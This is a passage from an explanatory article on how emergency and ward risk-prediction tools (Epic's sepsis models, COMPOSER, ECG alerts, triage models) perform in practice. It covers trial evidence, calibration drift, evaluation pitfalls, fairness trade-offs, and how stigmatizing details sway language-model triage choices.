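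Levin and colleagues say that the shorter stays made room for 9.6% more visits. They estimate that these visits raised the three departments' operating margin by $12.6 million, or by $0.9 million if each extra visit costs as much as an average one. They acknowledge that both figures would be smaller if something other than the tool caused part of the change.

The researchers also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed with it generally outperformed the tool alone, while those who rarely agreed with it did worse than the tool. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool, so the high-agreement nurses must have overruled it in the right cases. Taylor and colleagues point out that these may have been better nurses who would have done well without the software. To test this, a hospital would have to randomise nurses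 to work with or without the recommendations.

The researchers did not follow patients after the emergency department, so the study does not show whether they ended up healthier. The outcome also included intensive care admission, which makes the evidence somewhat circular. A doctor who sees a level 2 on the chart may be more willing to send a borderline patient to intensive care, and that patient then counts as a correct prediction.

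Several of the researchers stood to gain from good results. According to the disclosures in Levin's 2026 paper, Johns Hopkins licensed the tool to Radiometer, a Danaher Corporation subsidiary. Levin and Jeremiah Hinson are entitled to royalties and work for another Danaher subsidiary, and Andrew Taylor, the lead author of the original study, reports research funding from a third. Danaher also paid for the economic study. An independent team has more reason to look hard for other explanations of a before-and-after difference, though these interests do not make the figures wrong.

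### COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments

In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, the sepsis model that returns "indeterminate" when a patient's data look unfamiliar. It alerted the nurse when the predicted risk was high enough. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared deaths before and after this change in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, which covered 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023.

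After the alerts were introduced, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) than the rate forecast from pre-alert data, a relative reduction of 17%. The rate at which staff completed the recommended bundle of early sepsis care, which includes antibiotics, was 5 percentage points higher.

Comparing results with a forecast is better than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for improvement that was already under way. It can't account for a sudden change that coincided with the alerts, and there were only five months of data with the alerts switched on.

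Alerts can also change who is counted as having sepsis. Researchers usually identify sepsis in records partly from the tests and antibiotics that doctors order, and an alert prompts doctors to order both. Suppose a department has 100 patients with sepsis and 11 die. After the alerts begin, doctors also test and treat 15 people with milder infections, who now meet the definition and would have survived anyway. Mortality drops from 11% to 9.6%, although the alerts have saved nobody. An effect of this size could account for much of the San Diego result. Counting deaths among all emergency patients would avoid the problem, but so few of them have sepsis that a real benefit would be hard to detect.

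The study also does not show whether the "indeterminate" output was useful, because every alert came from the version that had it. In the original tests by Shashikumar and colleagues, the model returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of its predictions in patients without sepsis and about 8% in patients with it. This ratio is favourable because the model withheld far more potential false alarms than potential correct alerts. Still, it gave staff no estimate for about one in twelve predictions in patients who had sepsis.

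The San Diego group has since built a version in which a language model reads the clinical notes when the risk estimate is uncertain, but the published test measured its accuracy, not patient survival. The strongest newer evidence on sepsis alerts comes from a much simpler rule used on hospital wards. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that introduced an alert to 45 Saudi wards in random order. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The trial counted deaths among all patients on the wards, so changes in who was diagnosed with sepsis could not distort the result. It supports alerting staff to possible sepsis, but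 it can't show that a predicted risk works better than these three signs.

### Patients on either side of a threshold

A hospital that automatically flags patients whose risk score reaches a fixed threshold creates a natural experiment. If the threshold is 5%, patients at 4.9% and 5.1% are almost equally ill, but only the latter get a flag. A *regression discontinuity* study plots patients' outcomes against their scores, fits a line on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. If nothing else changes abruptly at that score, the gap is the effect of the flag.

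Gallo and colleagues (2024) used this method at Stanford in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The Epic Deterioration Index scored how likely each ward patient was to get suddenly worse, and a score past a threshold triggered an alert for the patient's nurse and doctor to confer. Of 9,938 patients on four wards, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. The outcome was any escalation, meaning a call to the hospital's rapid-response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

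The interval is so wide that the true benefit could be tiny or very large. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold. Patients with much higher scores might benefit more from an alert, or not at all if staff already know how ill they are. But patients near the threshold matter most when a hospital is deciding whether to move it. If an alert prevents one escalation for every ten patients at the current threshold, patients slightly below it would probably benefit too, so the hospital has reason to consider lowering it. An emergency department could do the same analysis with its own flag, provided the condition is common enough that hundreds of patients score near the threshold.

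One weakness of the Stanford outcome is that it counts rapid-response calls as failures. An alert that brings a doctor to the bedside may make the call unnecessary because the patient improves, or merely because a doctor is already there. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, which uses the same index, wanted more of these calls, so a high score there notifies the rapid-response team without waiting for ward staff to decide. Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality was 18% lower.

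Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that the automatic notices also came with more rapid-response activations. Xi describes the lower mortality as an association, whereas Europa Press' headline, *Una IA reduce un 18% la mortalidad de los pacientes hospitalizados* (2026), presents the AI as the cause. Xi's wording is safer because a hospital that reorganises its emergency response around an alert changes a good deal besides the alert. If the benefit is real, the rule about who must respond may have contributed as much as the model.

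Both studies concern ward patients, whom nurses check repeatedly over several days, whereas a triage flag often has to be based on a single set of vital signs.

### A randomised trial of ECG alerts

The best-known randomised evidence that a risk flag saves lives comes from two hospitals in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. A model used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death. In the intervention group, the doctor received the model's report, plus a warning message if the patient was at high risk. In the control group, the doctor received neither.

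Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The upper end of the interval is just below 1, which would mean no effect, so the overall result was only just statistically significant.

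The benefit was concentrated among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and if the warnings caused the benefit, it should appear among these patients. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care, which is a plausible way the warnings could have improved survival, although the researchers say the precise mechanism remains unclear.

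The difference in cardiac deaths among high-risk patients is the most striking result but also the least reliable. In the intervention group, 0.2% of these patients died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. About one patient in ten was above the alert threshold, so each group had roughly 800 high-risk patients, and the percentages represent about 2 deaths and about 19. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio was 0.01 to 0.56. The alert may well prevent cardiac deaths, but a reduction of more than 90% would be extraordinary for a message that contains no instructions for the doctor.

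The software sent a warning when a patient's score was higher than those of 95% of a reference population, so the threshold was a rank rather than a probability. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* explains that about 10% of emergency and ward patients exceeded this level because they were sicker than that population. The trial shows that a warning at this level can help, but it does not show what ratio of harm between missed cases and false alarms the threshold implies, or whether a lower threshold would save more lives.

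The researchers randomised patients individually, according to a systematic review from August 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*). This makes the two groups similar, but a doctor would often have had patients in both. Doctors who learned from the warnings to look harder at certain ECGs might have treated control patients better too, which would hide part of the benefit. The trial could also overstate the benefit of making every patient eligible for a warning, because the warnings may have drawn attention and intensive care beds away from control patients. The Saudi trial partly avoids this problem by switching whole wards at once.

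Some of the researchers may profit from the software's use outside Taiwan's military hospitals, since their institution licensed it to the computer manufacturer Quanta. Even so, the trial's focus on reducing deaths was new. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *when medical ai is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had this as its primary aim. More than two years later, the Taiwanese trial was still the only one in the August 2026 review to report a mortality benefit as its main result.

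### Newer ECG trials

Later trials have not found the same effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial involving several of the same researchers, tested an alert for hearts that pump weakly. Mortality was 4.3% in one group and 4.5% in the other. The alert made no overall difference to how many patients had a heart ultrasound, the test that would confirm the problem, so it had little chance of changing survival. In another trial, an alert for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, led doctors other than heart specialists to prescribe more anti-clotting drugs but had no significant effect on strokes or deaths.

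The clearest success in an emergency department is an alert for heart attacks that need an immediate procedure to reopen a blocked artery. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, reports that the alert cut the time from a patient's arrival to the procedure from 96 minutes to 82. This kind of heart attack is well suited to a flag because an ECG often shows it clearly, hospitals have a team ready to treat it, and everyone agrees on the next step. A flag for aortic dissection based on triage data relies on a much less certain signal and leads to a scan that most flagged patients will turn out not to need.

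### The October 2026 meta-analysis

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent summary of research on triage models themselves, and the source of the pooled AUC of 0.874 mentioned earlier. It covers 27 studies of AI and remote triage, but the pooled figure comes from four that date from 2018 to 2021. In those four, the models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of conventional triage. The studies varied so much that a model in a new setting could plausibly have an AUC from 0.803 to 0.922.

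Calibration and threshold-level performance were reported too patchily to pool, and the AUC alone doesn't show how a model performs at a particular threshold. If the scores of patients with and without the condition follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.874 allows a sensitivity of 63% at a specificity of 90%, or 86% at a specificity of 70%. On the same assumption, the flag in the hypothetical department, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would need an AUC of about 0.93, which is higher than any of the four pooled models achieved.

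Reviewers also disagree about how good the underlying studies are. Ashour and colleagues rated only 1 of 14 prediction studies as having a low risk of bias, while Mohamed and colleagues, using the same checklist, gave that rating to 11 studies in their review. The two reviews cover mostly different studies, but the checklist leaves room for judgement. The stricter view seems more appropriate because so many studies omit calibration.

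The 27 studies include almost no evidence on what happens when nurses use a model. The only randomised trial among them tested remote triage. The main 2025 report on the Yale tool is not one of the 27, but a related paper by Hinson and colleagues is. Ashour and colleagues rated that paper at serious risk of bias because it compared periods before and after adoption without a control group.

The review calculates the benefits of AI-assisted triage rather than reporting observed ones. It applies published sensitivities and specificities to a hypothetical 10,000 emergency visits, usually assuming that 5% to 10% of patients are critically ill when a study did not report the share. Compared with conventional triage, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and produce 45 to 120 more false flags. At worst, that is ten extra false flags for each extra patient found, which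 is well within the limit of a hospital that would accept 19.

In the hypothetical department, the flag produced about 30 false alarms for each extra patient found. One reason for the difference is that the review's calculation replaces conventional triage with the model, so better ranking can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, whereas a flag added to a nurse's decision can only increase the number of patients classed as urgent. The calculation also counts every correctly flagged patient as a case caught, even if the nurse would overrule the flag or no doctor would be free to respond.

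## Why calibration fails in new hospitals, over time and between patient groups

A model's predicted risks can be accurate in the hospital where its developers fitted it but wrong in another hospital, or wrong in the same hospital a few years later, which is called drift. The condition may be rarer or more common than in the training data, and the patients may differ in other ways, such as having more illnesses at once. Staff may record data differently or use another definition of the condition, and doctors may change how they test and treat. The flag also changes who gets early care, which changes the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check it.

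### When the condition is half as common

Suppose developers fit a model in the hypothetical department, where 2% of patients have the dangerous condition, and a second hospital installs it where only 1% do. Nothing else differs, so patients with the condition look the same in both places, and so do patients without it. The real risk behind a displayed number then follows from the odds:

real odds = displayed odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

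A displayed risk of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Prevalence has fallen from 2% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by 0.495 (from 2/98 to 1/99), so the real odds are about 1 to 38 and the real risk is about 2.5%. A 5% threshold chosen because a missed case was judged 19 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent evaluation now works as if a missed case were about 38 times as bad.

The AUC, sensitivity and specificity don't change, so a vendor's report that gives only those three would look the same for both hospitals. But the flag's predictive value falls from 14% to about 7.5%. An intercept update, the simplest kind of recalibration, corrects the estimates by lowering every patient's score *z* by 0.70. The predicted risk for the man with the aortic dissection then falls from 8% to 4.1%, and he is no longer flagged. The estimate is still right, because only about 4 in 100 patients with his data at the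 second hospital have the condition.

Patient groups rarely differ in prevalence alone. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a sepsis model silently on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Among patients the triage nurse had assigned to ESI level 4, 0.1% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.95. At level 1, 18.2% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.74. A level 1 patient without sepsis usually has another serious condition, often with similar signs. Recalibration would not help the model distinguish these patients from those with sepsis.

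### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The model in that study comes from Epic Systems, whose record software covers 54% of US patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals installed, was a logistic regression that gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. The score was meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, as one researcher explains in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

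In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, about 7% of them with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC in this test was 0.63, compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value was 12%.

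Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check a broad group of patients, and that each health system has to tune the model before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, and a higher one would have pushed sensitivity below 33%. The 183 patients are a stronger argument for the model, but it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, or roughly 33 false alerts for each of the 183. A threshold of 6% implies accepting about 16 false alerts for each true one.

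Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and removed scores recorded after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition, but a hospital reading Epic's figure would have expected far more help than it got.

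### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

The timing problem was worse than the 2021 figures suggested. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) retested the first version on about 77,000 adults in hospital at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, with only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

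A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and often starts antibiotics. Those orders go into the record, and a model that uses the record can learn to associate them with sepsis. Software that only checked whether someone had ordered a blood culture would also score well on past cases, but it would give the doctor no new information. According to the University of Michigan, Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that the Epic model's data encode clinicians' suspicion in this way, perhaps unintentionally.

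According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published good results, including antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis. Both claims could be true, because an alert may remind busy staff to treat a patient they already suspect has sepsis, even if the model has detected nothing itself. Such a reminder would not help at triage, where the patient has just arrived and nobody has ordered anything. The relevant AUC for an urgent-evaluation flag is the one before the blood culture, although the study measured it in hospitalised patients rather than new arrivals.

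### Nine hospitals and two county emergency departments

The model's AUC also varied widely between hospitals that used the same version, from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that the model may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

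The explanation fits the results by triage level at Mass General Brigham, but nine hospitals is a small sample. Patel and colleagues obtained figures for each hospital. The two with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of patients, had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, where the rate ranged from about 4% to 8%, AUC hardly tracked the sepsis rate. A hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60, and one with 8.2% had 0.70. A hospital could not have predicted from its own sepsis rate how well the model would work there.

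The relation between a measurement and a disease can differ even between wards of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared the services of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on how many patients each service has, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, only lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was linked to sepsis in all nine services. Many developers train their models on intensive care records, which come from patients quite unlike those in the emergency department.

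The test closest to triage is *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which examined all 145,885 adult visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Alerts were live at Epic's recommended threshold of 6, and the software raised one in 4.9% of visits. For sepsis within six hours of the alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Sensitivity over the whole hospital stay was about 42%, but half of the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and that figure includes them.

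Even 14.7% is too high, because the calculation leaves out about 1,700 septic patients whose alert came at the wrong time. If they count as misses, the alert preceded sepsis by six hours or less in 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%.

The model failed because most patients who became septic never reached a score of 6. Calibration at that threshold was not obviously the problem, since patients who have just reached 6 should have about a 6% chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and the observed rate was 7.6%. Recalibration could not have fixed the model, because raising every score would also have flagged a great many healthy patients.

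Ostermayer and colleagues think that racial differences between their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black, and the people in Epic's training data probably contributed. Their data don't support this very well, because sepsis rates did not differ significantly between racial groups and the paper does not compare the alert's sensitivity between them. The different definition of sepsis is at least as likely an explanation, since the Houston team dated sepsis from the first signs of organ damage and Epic had not.

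### Alerts during the first weeks of COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 changed the patients at every hospital at once. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, the hospitals' patient count fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

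Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with an alert only from 9% to 14%. The share reached 21%, so the remaining patients must also have been scoring higher. The study did not check how many alerted patients had sepsis, so it is unknown whether those higher scores were wrong. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so the alerts may have been as accurate as before. They were still less useful, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial infections, which need antibiotics. Even a calibrated flag can become less useful when the condition behind it changes or too few staff are available to respond.

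### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can refit it to its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts, which come from Epic. The study is the largest outside test of the second version and covered 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had refitted the model. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score in each system at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

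| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

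The revised model beat the original at every site and every threshold. It also depends much less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, where the AUC was 0.89, Dutta and colleagues found no drop for predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUC fell to 0.75 for those made before the first lactate test.

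The third row of the table shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would catch more than 60% with Michigan's threshold of 14 but have many more false alerts. Thresholds would vary somewhat between hospitals even with perfect calibration, because patients with sepsis score higher where the disease is easier to recognise.

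The last row matters most for triage because a triage flag has to work in the first hour. Epic advises against relying on the score during that hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed nearly a third of all sepsis cases.

Dutta and colleagues state that 60 on the revised score does not mean a 60% risk either. They divided the scores by 100, treated them as probabilities and found an expected calibration error of 0.05, which they took as a sign of better calibration than under two other definitions of sepsis. But only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had a lower error, 0.029. To set the threshold from a cost ratio, a hospital must first convert the scores into risks using data from its own patients.

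#### Three definitions, two ways of counting

The same study shows how much depends on the definition. The patients and the scores stayed the same throughout:

| Definition of sepsis | Purpose | Patients who met it | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |

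A model calibrated to Sepsis-3 would overstate risk by a factor of about 2.4, on average, at a hospital that counts cases by SEP-1, even if the patients were the same.

The onset of sepsis is as hard to define as the disease itself. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read case histories drawn from eight real patients and said they would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the four-system test, the revised model's median warning before onset was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but an alert that counts as early in such a test may arrive after many doctors would have started treatment.

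The way researchers count predictions can also change how well a model appears to perform. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model silently, without refitting it, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each stay by its highest score, using only the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct.

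Patients with sepsis typically stayed almost a week, while patients without it typically stayed less than five hours and so had little time to reach a high score. This difference makes the model look better than it is under the first method. A flag raised once, at triage, needs to be tested on the single score available at that moment, because a later peak or an average over several days doesn't show how well that score performs.

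### When treatment changes the outcome

Once staff act on a flag, the records no longer show what would have happened without it. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients an 8% risk of collapsing within a day, so 80 would collapse if nobody intervened. With a threshold of 5%, the software flags them all, and early treatment prevents half of the collapses. The records then show 40 collapses, or 4%. The 40 patients whose collapse was prevented look like false alarms, and the model seems to overstate risk twofold.

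An analyst who doesn't account for the early treatment that flagged patients received will recalibrate their predicted risk from 8% to 4%. Similar patients will then fall below the threshold and get neither a flag nor early treatment, so the rate of collapse will return to 80 in 1,000. A hospital can avoid this by fitting the correction to patients from before the flag went live.

This applies only to outcomes that treatment can prevent. A torn aorta is already present when the patient arrives, so a correct flag for aortic dissection still counts as correct after prompt surgery. The bias here instead makes the flags look more accurate than they are. Doctors scan flagged patients and find the tear, but an unflagged patient may go home and die without a diagnosis, and the missing flag will be counted as correct.

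With sepsis, both biases can occur at once. Early antibiotics may stop an infection before it damages any organ, so the patient never meets the definition of sepsis. An alert can also add milder cases to the sepsis count, as may have happened in San Diego, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this second problem in their four-system test, but they are reassured that sepsis rates did not change after the revised model went live and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. The steady rate is only partly reassuring, because the two effects could cancel out.

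Using a model can also harm patients while improving its measured discrimination. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that some models keep good discrimination after deployment even though using them makes a group of patients worse off. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 60% predicted risk of death and 100 with a 20% risk, and the predictions are accurate when all patients receive full treatment. The AUC is 0.71. Doctors then withhold intensive care from the first group because they consider it futile, and 90 of those patients die instead of 60. The AUC rises to 0.85 because the predicted risks now separate patients who die from those who survive more clearly.

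An urgent-evaluation flag is safer in this respect, because a high predicted risk brings more care. The danger would return if a crowded hospital used the same prediction to decide which patients it could not save. The paper's other main result is that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for making decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes. If a flag for preventable collapse still has a perfect calibration curve a year after launch, the hospital should check whether anyone is responding to it. A perfect curve is no cause for concern when the flag predicts a condition already present on arrival, such as a dissection.

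### One threshold for everyone

Even a model that is equally well calibrated for two groups can catch very different shares of their cases. Imagine a department with 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, a threshold of 5% and a model whose predicted risks are exactly right in both groups:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk (flagged) | 500 | 50 |
| Patients with a 2% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 950 |
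| Have the condition | 60 | 24 |
| Sensitivity | 50 of 60 (83%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Specificity | 52% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 10% |

The flag misses four in five younger patients with the condition, even though it treats patients with the same risk alike. To raise sensitivity in the younger group to 83%, the hospital would have to flag most younger patients with a 2% risk while leaving older patients with the same risk in the queue. It would then be treating a missed case as 49 times as bad as an unnecessary flag for younger patients, but 19 times as bad for older ones. There may be an argument for this, since younger people usually have more years to lose, but the hospital should make it openly.

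The Tufts data show a similar pattern in practice. Tuttle and colleagues used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation:

| Group | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |
| Women | 2.9% | 59% | 89% | 13% |
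| Men | 3.8% | 65% | 86% | 16% |
| Black patients | 1.9% | 60% | 94% | 16% |
| White patients | 3.9% | 63% | 85% | 14% |

The model missed about two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis, although there were only 54 of them. Alerts for the youngest patients were correct 23% of the time, compared with 14% for the oldest. This may be because the score understates risk in young patients, so they have to be sicker to reach the threshold of 25. Or the young patients above the threshold may mostly have been far above it. Separate calibration curves for each age group would show whether the score understates young patients' risk. If it does, recalibrating it for age would catch more of those with sepsis without giving any patient's risk more weight than another's.

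The figures for Black and White patients illustrate a conflict between common standards of fairness. People may ask that a flag have the same sensitivity in every group, the same predictive value, or the same rate of false flags among patients without the condition. Simple counting ties the three together:

false-flag rate = prevalence odds × sensitivity × (1 − predictive value) / predictive value

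If a flag has the same sensitivity and predictive value in two groups, its false-flag rate in each group is proportional to the odds of having the condition in that group. An imperfect flag can therefore have equal sensitivity, predictive value and false-flag rates in both groups only if the condition is equally common in both. At Tufts, sepsis was twice as common in White patients as in Black patients, while sensitivity and predictive value were similar. As a result, the model flagged 15% of White patients without sepsis but only 6% of Black patients without sepsis. Adjusting the model to equalize these rates would make its sensitivity or predictive value differ between the groups.

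For an urgent-evaluation flag, calibration within each group seems the best starting point, because the cost ratio only makes sense if a displayed 5% means a 5% risk in every group. But calibration isn't enough by itself. In the invented department, 19 of the 24 younger patients with the condition are among the 950 whom the model can't tell apart. Such a gap in sensitivity is a reason to look for better data on that group, perhaps from an extra question at triage or an earlier test. Whether a hospital may set separate thresholds by race or sex is also a legal matter.

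#### Cases that nobody recorded

All these comparisons depend on the records identifying the condition equally well in every group. The usual definition of sepsis counts a patient only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues checked the revised model by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no large differences beyond those associated with the sepsis rate, but their sepsis cases don't include anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Suppose 100 patients in one group have sepsis and doctors never suspect it in 20 of them. If the model flags 48 of the other 80 and none of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 60% but its real sensitivity is 48%. The measured sepsis rate is also too low, so calibration looks fine even when the model understates the group's risk.

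*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites the study of 5.3 million Californian visits, which found that Black men were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than White women. A model that takes the nurse's triage level as an input, as the Luzhou model did, can carry such a difference into its own estimates. But a flag could also make triage fairer if it caught patients whose urgency nurses tend to underrate.

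There is little evidence on which of these happens. In their review, Ashour and colleagues report equity results that were projected from assumptions rather than observed in patients, and they call for calibration checks by subgroup before hospitals use such models routinely.

### One added detail in 221,556 comparisons

Because language models read free text, the way staff describe a patient can affect the result. Jarrett and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information*, which the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published in October 2026. They took records from emergency departments at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models chose which patient in each pair should have priority, according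 to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). Given only clinical information, all three did far better than chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026) reports the figures in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned models away from the right choice in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor detail did harm with every model and at both hospitals. Both percentages are the worst results for any model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller.

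Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm. This strengthens the main finding, because if any extra sentence were enough to disrupt the models, these would have done so too. Earlier work had found racial and gender bias in GPT-4's answers about invented patients, but Jarrett and colleagues used different models and compared their answers with what happened to real patients. The lack of consistent harm does not show that the models treat all groups equally, because a model can also infer a patient's background from other parts of a record.

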